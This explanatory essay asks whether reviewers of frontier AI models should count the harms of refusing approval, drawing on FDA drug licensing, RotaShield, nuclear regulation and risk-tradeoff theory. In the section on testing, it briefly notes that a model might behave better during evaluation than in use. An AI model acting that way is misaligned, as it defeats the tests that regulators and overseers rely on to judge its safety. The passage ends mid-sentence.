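# Should reviewers of a frontier AI model count the risks of refusing it?

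## What does it mean to count the risk of not approving a model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. Several governments want official testing of such models, and some researchers want a regulator with the power to refuse them. Any reviewer with that power needs an approval standard, which is the test a model must pass before its developer may train or release it.

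Under a safety-only standard, reviewers consider only the risks of the model itself. Under a balancing standard, they also consider what could happen if they refuse it. For example, patients may wait longer for a treatment, or a rival state may build a similar system with fewer precautions. A model with a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon and a good chance of speeding up cancer research could therefore fail under a safety-only standard but pass under a balancing one.

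Drug licensing is the usual comparison. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test a new product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may market it. A licence that requires only a fee or a completed form doesn't qualify. Carpenter doubts that this system would transfer easily to AI. Drug regulators can say what the product is (a molecule) and largely know what can go wrong with it, such as liver damage, for which they have long-established statistics. Neither is true of a frontier model. Weighing the risks of approval against those of refusal makes the review harder still, because reviewers must estimate both. Both this standard and one based on the model's safety alone already have supporters. Carpenter quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asking the US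 Congress for a regulator "balancing risks and benefit", and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposing that models be "safe before sale".

An international version of such a regulator is still only a proposal. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The body might have UN backing, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). That same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a UN Security Council meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). That standard is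 close to a safety-only test. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had publicly opposed global control of AI in July, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). In late November the head of the UN was still asking countries to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

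The two standards are harder to separate than they look, because somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The threshold refers only to harm, but whoever sets it takes benefits into account. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries add a middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. An inspector can apply limits like these without considering the value of electricity, even though whoever set them surely did. For AI, the hard question is whether reviewers may still approve a model that exceeds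 its risk threshold if refusing it looks worse.

### Three claims about refusal

People who think reviewers should count the risks of refusing a model tend to treat three separate claims as one. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while the others are false.

The delay claim is that people go unprotected or uncured while the reviewers deliberate. To support it, an advocate has to show how many people suffer the harm each month, what share of it the model would prevent, and how many months the review adds. The advocate also has to show that models already on the market can't do most of the same work. The UN's scientific panel on AI gave some reason to doubt this in November 2026. The panel said that countries can adapt openly available models or build narrow ones for particular tasks, and that the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models remain uncertain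 (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the brief). That weakens the delay claim for ordinary office work, but much less for a model that can do something no existing system can.

The permanent-loss claim, that refusal destroys the benefit for good, is stronger. It would need evidence that the same benefit couldn't come from a safer version next year, a different developer, or a method that doesn't use a frontier model. This is hard to show, since a developer can usually fix the fault and apply again. Carpenter also suggests that regulatory policies may be easier to reverse in AI than elsewhere. The loss is permanent for a patient who dies waiting, but an advocate who has already counted that death as a harm from delay can't count it again.

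One argument for counting the risk of refusal is that someone else will build the system anyway, with less care, so refusal raises the total risk. This argument requires evidence of substitution, meaning the extent to which someone else's project replaces the refused one. It also requires an estimate of the lead, meaning the time a rival would take to reach the leading developer's current capability, and a reason to think the rival's system would be more dangerous. Anyone making the argument must also explain how approval would change the outcome. If the rival will finish its system whatever the reviewers decide, approval leaves the world with two dangerous systems, unless the approved one protects people against the other or leads the rival to stop.

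### False approvals and false refusals

A reviewer can approve a model they should have refused (a false approval) or refuse one they should have approved (a false refusal). With the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer false approvals but more false refusals, and reducing both requires better evidence.

The public blames regulators more for approving a harmful product than for refusing a beneficial one. When an approved product kills people, the victims and the official who approved it can be identified, but most of the people a wrongly refused product would have saved never find out. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes two tendencies that help explain the difference. One is loss aversion, which means that people dislike a loss much more than they like a gain of the same size, so a deterioration from the status quo seems worse than an improvement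 that never came. The other is the availability heuristic, which means that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. This is partly why air crashes alarm people more than heat waves do. Sunstein is writing about public attitudes to risk, so applying his account to officials' incentives is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since officials answer to that public.

Frontier AI may not follow the pattern. The party that loses from a refusal would be a rich developer, which would object through its lawyers and press office, perhaps with support from a government that fears falling behind. Fearing false approvals more than false refusals is also not always a bias. If a false approval could cause an irreversible catastrophe, while a false refusal delays a model by a year, reviewers ought to fear the false approval more.

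### Target risks and countervailing risks

The standard terms for this problem come from health and environmental regulation, particularly Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The target risk is the one a regulator sets out to reduce. A countervailing risk is one the regulator creates or increases in doing so. Risk-risk tradeoff analysis means estimating both before acting.

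Countervailing risks come in four types, depending on whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it affects the same people. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) reproduces the grid and discusses many cases, including those in the third column here.

| Type | New harm compared with the old | Case from health and environmental policy | Hypothetical AI case |
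|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind, same people | A ban on cyclamate sweeteners over cancer sends consumers to saccharin, which tests also linked to cancer | Reviewers refuse a model that could help hackers attack hospitals; the same hospitals lose the tool that would have found their security flaws |
| Risk substitution | Different kind, same people | A flame retardant in children's pyjamas protects them from fire and raises their risk of cancer | Reviewers refuse a medical model over dosing errors; the same patients go undiagnosed |
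| Risk transfer | Same kind, different people | Recycling lead batteries moves lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours | A developer refused in member countries releases its fraud-prone model elsewhere, and the fraud moves with it |
| Risk transformation | Different kind, different people | Tighter fuel-economy rules cut toxic pollution and put drivers in less safe cars | Refusal lowers the risk of a biological attack at home; a rival state gains a military advantage over its neighbours |

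In this grid, "risk substitution" means a change in the kind of harm. It does not refer to another developer replacing a refused project.

The grid helps identify who bears the risk of a refusal. In a transfer or a transformation, a refusal protects one group of people and exposes another, and a lower total risk doesn't help the second group. An international body would face this problem constantly, because some of the people affected would live in countries that never joined it.

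Some tradeoffs between risks can be eased, as Wiener (1998) illustrates with airbags in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. By 1997, American driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weakening the airbags would save some children, but more adults would die. A better-designed airbag could protect both groups. Reviewers of AI models also have options between approval and refusal, such as giving security teams access first or requiring another safeguard before release. Reviewers who look for such options may be able to greatly reduce a countervailing risk.

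The founders of this method were also cautious about what their examples showed. Wiener thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, and concedes that people had exaggerated some of the tradeoffs. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), grants that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without any obvious shift of risk. So it isn't enough to point out that a refusal could backfire. Wiener also insists on counting only the added danger. For a worker who removes asbestos, that is the danger of that job minus the danger of the job the worker would otherwise have had. By the same logic, only the extra danger that a refusal causes counts against it, and whatever a rival would have done anyway counts on neither side.

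Reviewers who count side effects also have to decide how far along the causal chain to go. Some effects are immediate, as when workers stir up fibres by removing asbestos that would have been safer left alone. Others pass through a market, as when costly safety rules for nuclear plants may push utilities towards coal. The most indirect pass through national income, on the theory that expensive rules make people poorer and poorer people die younger. Rascoff and Revesz treat all three as related, with the causal link weakening from the first to the last. The argument about rivals is well towards the weak end, since it depends on the decisions of a foreign government.

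American air-quality law shows how hard it is to keep such effects out of a safety standard. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that protect public health, and the courts have held that the agency may not consider costs when setting them. Industry groups challenged its limit on ground-level ozone, arguing that although ozone harms the lungs, it also screens out ultraviolet light, so less ozone could mean more skin cancer and cataracts. The agency replied that the law concerned ozone only as a pollutant. A federal appeals court disagreed and told the agency to study the question. The agency did, and judged the lost protection negligible compared with the gains. When the Supreme Court decided the case in 2001, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that the agency may consider whether a rule "promotes safety overall".

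A charter for AI reviewers could copy that position by letting them count lost lives but not lost profits. But lost profits can be presented as a cause of lost lives. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace rule covering more than 600 air contaminants, arguing that it would eliminate jobs and so make workers less healthy. Congressional investigators found that the office had improperly used this argument to get around a statutory ban on weighing costs, and the office backed down. A developer could similarly argue that refusing its model would slow economic growth and so lead to deaths.

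### Precaution in every direction

Sunstein argues that nobody can be cautious about everything. He criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Regulation carries possible risks too. If nuclear power is banned, utilities may burn more coal. If drug testing is slow, sick people go without drugs that work. Limits on naval exercises, meant to protect whales, may weaken a country's defences. The principle therefore forbids these measures, but it also forbids doing without them, because nuclear accidents, bad drugs and harm to whales are possible risks as well. Sunstein thinks people find the principle usable only because they overlook some of the risks.

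The claims about AI fit his terms fairly well. The delay and permanent-loss claims concern what he calls opportunity benefits, the goods that regulation takes away. The rival claim concerns substitute risks, the hazards that regulation creates.

Despite this argument, a safety-only standard still gives reviewers an answer, because it counts one set of risks and ignores the others. But its defenders can't claim that caution alone requires it. They need a further reason for leaving out the other risks: perhaps reviewers can't estimate them, developers would exploit them, or another institution should handle them. Sunstein's argument doesn't favour approval either. He accepts weaker forms of precaution, which let a government act before there is proof of harm, and he wants low-probability catastrophes to get careful attention. He thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves to be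 taken extremely seriously, even though the expected toll is one death.

### The side benefits of refusing

Rascoff and Revesz object that people who practise tradeoff analysis look for the side harms of regulation but never for its side benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide by exhaust fumes. Cutting greenhouse gases also tends to reduce ordinary air pollution. They trace the omission to the method's rise alongside the deregulation drives of the 1980s and 1990s, and say the bias remained after scholars and judges with other views adopted it.

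Graham and Wiener had anticipated the complaint. They expected side benefits to be rarer than side harms, because organised groups push risks onto people who have no voice in the decision, and nothing comparable produces side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this reasoning could apply at most to transfers and transformations, where the harm moves to new people, and not to offsets or risk substitutions. They add that regulators usually hear from opposing groups, some of which care about many risks at once. Their answer seems right. It shows that nobody may simply assume side benefits are negligible, though it doesn't establish how large they are in a given case.

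With the missing term restored, the effect of a refusal on total risk is simple to write down:

net reduction in risk = *T* − *C* + *A*

*T* is the fall in the target risk, *C* the rise in countervailing risks, and *A* the fall in any other risks. An analyst who estimates *C* carefully but leaves *A* at zero will approve too many models. For a frontier model, *A* might include a lower risk of theft, since a model that was never trained can't be stolen. Risks might also fall because security teams gain months to repair old software, or because testing improves across the industry. Carpenter notes that firms run more experiments when the regulator's bar is higher than their own. These effects are as speculative as the rival claim, and reviewers should demand as much evidence for them.

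There are three broad views on how a reviewing body should treat the consequences of refusing a model. Some people would exclude them and judge the model alone. Others would weigh them fully, because they consider a death from delay as bad as a death from a faulty model. A third group would either count them only within limits, such as a fixed maximum risk that no benefit can override, or have technical reviewers report on the model's dangers and leave the rest to governments in a separate political decision.

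## How do existing regulators treat the benefits lost when they refuse?

US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh a medicine's benefits to patients when deciding whether to license it, because every useful drug also harms some of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, long had to decide whether a plant was safe enough without considering the value of its electricity. Since 2024, Congress and the president have told the NRC to consider benefits too, including kinds that the FDA leaves out.

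### Drugs: benefits and risks for the same patients

A standard that considered only safety would bar most drugs, even aspirin, which can cause stomach bleeding. Before 1962 the US drug statute mentioned only safety, but the FDA interpreted it to include effectiveness. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes a former head of the agency as saying that a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of babies, would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the FDA did approve thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent exposure during pregnancy.

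The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how the agency weighs a new drug's benefits against its risks. Reviewers ask how serious the disease is, what treatments patients already have, how much the new drug helped in trials, and what harm it did. They also ask whether a warning label, a restriction on who may prescribe the drug, or a further study would make the harm tolerable. Reviewers give most of their answers as written judgements, and no formula turns those answers into a decision. The FDA accepts that some uncertainty will remain when it decides, for instance about how often a rare side effect occurs or whether the benefit lasts.

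The FDA uses a narrow balancing standard, which compares two outcomes for the people who would take the drug. With opioid painkillers it also considers people who might get hold of someone else's pills, and with vaccines it can consider the people whom a vaccinated child would no longer infect. But it doesn't consider what the drug will cost, whether refusal would bankrupt the company, whether a Chinese firm would reach the market first, or what will happen to patients in countries that follow its lead. In the terms of Graham and Wiener's grid, the FDA deals mainly with offsets and risk substitutions, where the same people gain and lose, while the claims about rivals in AI are mostly about transfers and transformations.

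### What did the 1962 drug law cost?

A reviewer can weigh only the drugs that companies submit, not the ones they never develop because testing would cost too much. The best-known attempt to count such undeveloped drugs concerns the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster.

The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over how they tested it. Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, however long that took, whereas the old law had let them sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed period of at most 180 days.

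Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient never sold before. American companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from before the 1962 amendments to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. Extended past 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many as Britain from 1966 to 1971.

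Peltzman used sales data to test whether the drugs lost after the 1962 law would have been useless. If salesmen had been misleading doctors before the law, doctors should have bought a lot of each new drug at first and less as they learned that it didn't work. Sales held up over the first four years, which suggested that few of the drugs had been ineffective. Peltzman then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for the drugs and what they did pay. Each year's new drugs had been worth about $491 million in lasting surplus before the law and $82 million after it. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

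The result was surprising, so Peltzman looked for signs that experts disagreed with the market. Hospitals, which often had committees to choose their drugs, were slow to buy the new drugs of 1960 to 1962, but within four years those drugs had nearly as large a share of hospital sales as of sales elsewhere. But ratings by the American Medical Association suggested that ineffective drugs had been more common before 1962. On a deliberately pessimistic reading, waste consumed about a third of the surplus, which still left a large net loss.

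The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973, which Seidman describes in detail. Officials correctly pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already accounted for that. Their better argument was that, by their count, the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list did show a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, attacked the use of sales as a measure of value, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often but that most experts thought they should hardly use. This objection is serious because, if doctors prescribe badly, their willingness to prescribe a drug is weak evidence of how much good it does.

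Nelson also demanded the name of a single valuable drug that Americans couldn't get. Peltzman, an economist, declined to argue pharmacology but mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol was an unlucky choice, because by 1976 its maker had withdrawn it from general use for damaging some patients' eyes and scarring the lining of the abdomen. Still, the FDA's position was weaker than it sounded, because officials said that Americans lacked no drug "known to be safe and effective", but the FDA decided what counted as known. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had more success by comparing American and British medicines one by one. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff blamed a single distrustful official. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the claim that Americans were missing nothing.

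The hearings also give some direct evidence about the fear of false approvals. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, could not find one congressional hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but there had been too many hearings criticizing approvals for his staff to count.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, still blame the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives. Peltzman's article can't support that claim, because it compares lost benefits with money wasted on useless drugs and deliberately leaves safety out. Peltzman attempted the safety comparison in a longer study, and concluded that Americans would probably be better off accepting more thalidomide-like accidents in return for faster cures. Seidman calls that comparison highly speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the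 law had prevented. The fall in new drugs is well documented, and the law very probably caused much of it. Whether the law did more harm than good also depends on how many disasters it prevented, and those are as hard to count as the drugs that never reached patients.

### How many useless drugs should a regulator let through?

By convention, most drug trials allow a drug that does nothing at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The limit is the same for a fatal cancer and a mild complaint. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what the limit would be if regulators set it to minimize total harm to patients.

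An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), under the same title, gives the full calculation. A drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. The expected harm from a trial and the decision that follows it is

expected harm = *p*₀*c*₁(*N*α + *n*) + *p*₁*c*₂*N*(β + γ*n*)

The first half covers drugs that don't work. Here *p*₀ is the probability that the drug is useless, *c*₁ the harm its side effects do to each patient, *N* the number of patients with the disease, and α the chance of a false approval. The *n* people who receive the drug in the trial suffer the side effects whatever the regulator decides. The second half covers drugs that do work. Here *p*₁ is the probability that the drug works, *c*₂ the harm to each patient who goes without it, and β the chance of a false refusal. The last term, γ*n*, is the harm from delay, since a larger trial takes longer and everyone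 with the disease waits. At the paper's value of γ, a trial with 1,000 people in each group does patients about 4 percent as much harm through delay as an outright refusal would.

For *c*₂ they used official American figures on death and disability from each disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For *c*₁ they used a single figure, 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. They assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working. These are some of the 2015 results:

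| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best limit on false approval | Conventional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 2.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
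| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. If their assumptions hold, the same convention is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

It's worth seeing how radical the pancreatic figure is. For a trial of a given size, the formula implies that a regulator should approve whenever

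(probability of the results if the drug works) ÷ (probability of the results if it doesn't) > *p*₀*c*₁ ÷ *p*₁*c*₂

If the drug is as likely to work as not, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.07 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.1. The regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug even when the results are nearly ten times as likely if the drug is useless as if it works. A wrongful refusal harms each patient about ten times as much as a wrongful approval, so a small chance of a cure is worth taking. For prostate cancer the threshold is 1.4, so the results have to favour the drug slightly.

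The result depends heavily on the assumption of even odds that a candidate drug works, and nobody knows the true odds precisely. If only one candidate in ten works, the formula allows a false approval rate of about 9 percent for pancreatic cancer instead of 28, with a trial of the same size. That is still well above 2.5 percent. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, and the chance that people would stop trusting approvals if many approved drugs did nothing.

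The FDA has shown some willingness to move away from a single limit on false approvals. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), its 2026 draft guidance lets companies propose some trials that don't use the standard false approval rate, if the FDA agrees and the companies can justify the design in other ways.

Reviewers of a frontier model could borrow the structure of this calculation, but the number of users would matter in a different way. In the drug formula, *N* multiplies both kinds of error after the trial, because a drug harms or helps only the people who take it. The number of patients therefore largely drops out, leaving a comparison between two harms to one patient. A model that helps somebody start an epidemic harms people who never used it, so the harm from false approval could be enormous even if the model had few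 users. No national health survey contains an estimate of that harm.

### RotaShield and the children outside the calculation

Even when the figures are good, a national regulator can leave most of the affected people out of them. This happened with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. Its trials had included about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to settle whether it caused intussusception, a rare blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases in vaccinated babies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. In October the agency's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market. Later estimates put the risk at roughly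 one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

This decision was reasonable for American children. Rotavirus put many of them in hospital but killed only a few dozen a year, because hospitals could treat the dehydration. Worldwide, the virus was killing more than 400,000 children a year, or about one in every 300 born, nearly all of them in poorer countries. At that rate, roughly 33 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children would die of rotavirus. If the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 16 children for each case of intussusception it caused. More of those cases would be fatal where surgeons are scarce, but even if all of them had been, the vaccine would have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

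When the World Health Organization convened experts in Geneva in early 2000 to discuss the use of RotaShield in other countries, participants from developing countries said their governments could hardly give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe, even though no American agency had forbidden its use abroad. The manufacturer had also stopped selling it. The United States didn't license another rotavirus vaccine until 2006, and the World Health Organization didn't recommend rotavirus vaccination for every country until 2009.

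The delay also had a side benefit that should be counted. The makers of the next two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to look for a risk like RotaShield's. Poorer countries eventually got vaccines with much better evidence of safety, and parents had more reason to trust them. Even so, the American decision meant years of waiting for children whom the decision-makers had no duty to consider.

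RotaShield's withdrawal is the strongest case in drug regulation for counting foreign losses. It supports the delay claim, and it applies to AI when other governments copy a prominent reviewer or a developer withdraws a refused model everywhere. It doesn't support the rival claim, because nobody responded to the withdrawal by rushing out a more dangerous vaccine. The vaccine's side effects were also limited to the children who received it, so a poor country could have accepted the risk without exposing its neighbours. A government that licensed a dangerous AI model might not be able to keep the harm within its borders.

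### Nuclear power: a floor that cost may not lower

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a reactor only if it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined the phrase. In practice, the commission writes detailed safety rules and presumes that a plant that complies with them is adequately safe. The NRC inherited this duty in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. After critics complained that the two jobs conflicted, Congress broke up the agency, giving safety regulation to the NRC and promotion to another agency.

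Ten years later the commission adopted a rule on backfitting, which means ordering the owner of a licensed plant to improve it. Under the rule, the commission would weigh the cost of an improvement against the safety it would add. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it could have let the commission consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The judges read the Act as requiring the commission to secure adequate protection whatever that costs the owner, and as allowing it to consider cost only when demanding safety beyond that level. The NRC rewrote the rule accordingly, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

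This arrangement combines a safety-only standard with a balancing one by setting a minimum level of safety and allowing balancing above it. The court also accepted that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, so somebody still has to choose the minimum. The ruling concerned economic costs, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the commission could count deaths from coal smoke if a utility burned coal instead.

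Supporters of nuclear power have long thought that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should count the benefits lost when it refuses a reactor. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group, has argued that the NRC ignores the harm done when reactors never open. In 2024 Congress moved some way towards that view with the ADVANCE Act, which required the commission to rewrite its mission statement. Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), quotes the key passage, which says the NRC should regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act left the NRC's duty of adequate protection in place.

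President Donald Trump went further in the order, which he signed in May 2025. It requires the NRC, when making licensing decisions, to consider what more nuclear power would do for "our economic and national security in addition to safety, health, and environmental considerations". Trump complained that the commission had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the domestic and geopolitical harm this caused. He also argued that other sources of energy carry risks, such as air pollution. He noted that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, while only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. These figures show that construction collapsed, but not how much of the collapse the NRC caused, since costs, interest rates and demand for electricity also changed.

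The White House's publicity for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), refers to "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy", but the order itself requires the NRC to consider the benefits "in addition to" safety and to act consistently with existing law. An executive order can't repeal the Atomic Energy Act. On the most natural reading, the 1987 floor still applies, and the new considerations affect how fast the commission works and how much it requires above that floor.

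But the floor can also move if officials change their estimate of the danger. The NRC has long assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer, and has required operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Trump called this approach unscientific and told the commission to reconsider it and think about fixed limits instead. If the NRC decided that small doses were harmless, a plant could meet the test of adequate protection with fewer precautions, without anyone putting a value on its electricity. A reviewer of AI models who isn't allowed to count the benefits of approval could still, under political pressure, lower their estimate of the risks.

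Much of the order concerns procedure, which may matter more than the new wording. The NRC must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months and on an extension for an existing one within a year, and the fees it can charge are capped. It must cut staff, although it may expand the teams that license new reactors, and it must reduce its independent committee of safety experts to the legal minimum. Where the military or the Department of Energy has already tested a design, the NRC may examine only the risks that are new to civilian use. Unless it becomes more efficient, a reviewer with too little time and too few experts will approve more unsafe designs and refuse more safe ones. Refusing an application also meets the deadline, so which mistake becomes more common depends on what the officials fear.

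In January 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a mission statement about enabling the safe use of nuclear technology for the benefit of society. Its fee rule for that year cut the hourly charge for developers of advanced reactors by more than half, as the ADVANCE Act required. Neither change altered the test that a reactor has to pass. Trump gave the NRC until February 2026 to propose a wholesale revision of its safety rules and until that November to finish it.

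People disagree about the order mostly over whether the commission can still refuse a reactor. The White House presents the order as a way to end dependence on foreign technology and revive an industry. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that damaging the NRC's independence would all but guarantee a serious accident and would hurt the industry too. His forecast is hard to test, since accidents are rare and new reactors take years to build, but the worry about independence is sound. The president who told the commission to count national-security benefits also set a target of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, and a commissioner who refuses a reactor now makes that target harder to reach.

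### Could a frontier model go through a drug trial?

In both regimes, the regulator at least knows what it is licensing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether an AI regulator could know this too. They develop Carpenter's earlier doubts into conditions. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the firm, see that tests take place, trust what the tests measure, and stop people from bypassing the system.

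Drug-style approval is harder to apply to AI models because they can change after approval. A pill's chemistry stays the same, but a customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to software that lets it do more, and either change can alter its risks. Reviewers would have to decide which changes create a new product. They might also have to act earlier than drug regulators do, because a thief could copy a model that its developer never released, whereas an abandoned drug is fairly harmless on a shelf. For that reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run.

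Testing is the deeper problem, since AI lacks medicine's large trials and long record of known harms. Tests of AI models often depend on experts who try to provoke bad behaviour, and they look for the dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on American mortgage companies before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than it does in use. A promise to study the model after approval wouldn't necessarily make up for these weaknesses. Drug companies promised 85 follow-up studies for medicines approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises.

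Other conditions look more favourable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could help a regulator notice unreported projects. High costs may also keep the number of developers small. The history of drug regulation gives a reason to doubt that strict rules always drive business to lax countries, since Europe's rules were once weaker than America's but moved towards the American standard. Carpenter and Ezell still think common rules matter more for AI than for medicines, because the harm can spread across borders. They conclude that the conditions may not exist yet, and that governments could create them by starting with lighter rules and learning, as the FDA took decades to acquire its present powers. They acknowledge that this plan could fail if the first severe accident leaves nobody a chance to learn from it.

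They say less about how a reviewer would test the benefits, though a balancing standard needs those tests just as much. A drug application names a disease, a group of patients and a result, such as longer survival. Researchers can then randomly assign patients to the new drug or the existing treatment and compare the outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single use. Its developer may expect it to help with chemistry, tutoring and tax returns, and much of the benefit will depend on what customers build with it.

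A reviewer could still test particular claims. The 1962 drug law, which defines an effective drug as one that does what its maker claims, offers a model. If a developer said that its system helped doctors find tumours, a hospital could randomly assign doctors to use either the new system or the best one already on sale. The difference between the two groups' results would be the added benefit lost by refusing the system. A test score alone would be weaker evidence than such a trial. Drug regulators often accept early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of evidence that patients live longer, and researchers still argue about how well those signs predict what patients care about. A model's score on a chemistry exam is surely a less reliable sign that it will lead to a new medicine.

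No trial could measure the benefit of keeping ahead of a rival state, because there would be no control group. The NRC has the same difficulty when it considers national security. It can record a judgement about the value of more reactors, but it can't test that judgement as the FDA tests a drug.

A good trial would also cover much less than the reviewer would be approving. The tumour study would show a benefit from one use by one group of doctors, while the risk of releasing the model would come from everything anyone could do with it. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, but they can't turn it into a different kind of product. If the benefit comes from hospital use and the danger from general release, the trial supports giving the model to hospitals.

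## How much is lost when a frontier model is delayed?

Refusing a model usually only delays its benefits, so reviewers who count forgone benefits need to know what people lose during the delay and what the delay achieves. A delay is justified if it reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by more than the value lost in the meantime. To compare the two, reviewers need a common unit, and the easiest is deaths.

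### What must a year's delay achieve?

Suppose advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a failed launch would kill everyone, and only people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Someone who dies during the delay loses the same very long life they would lose in the catastrophe, so the two deaths count equally. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points.

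More exactly, waiting is better if

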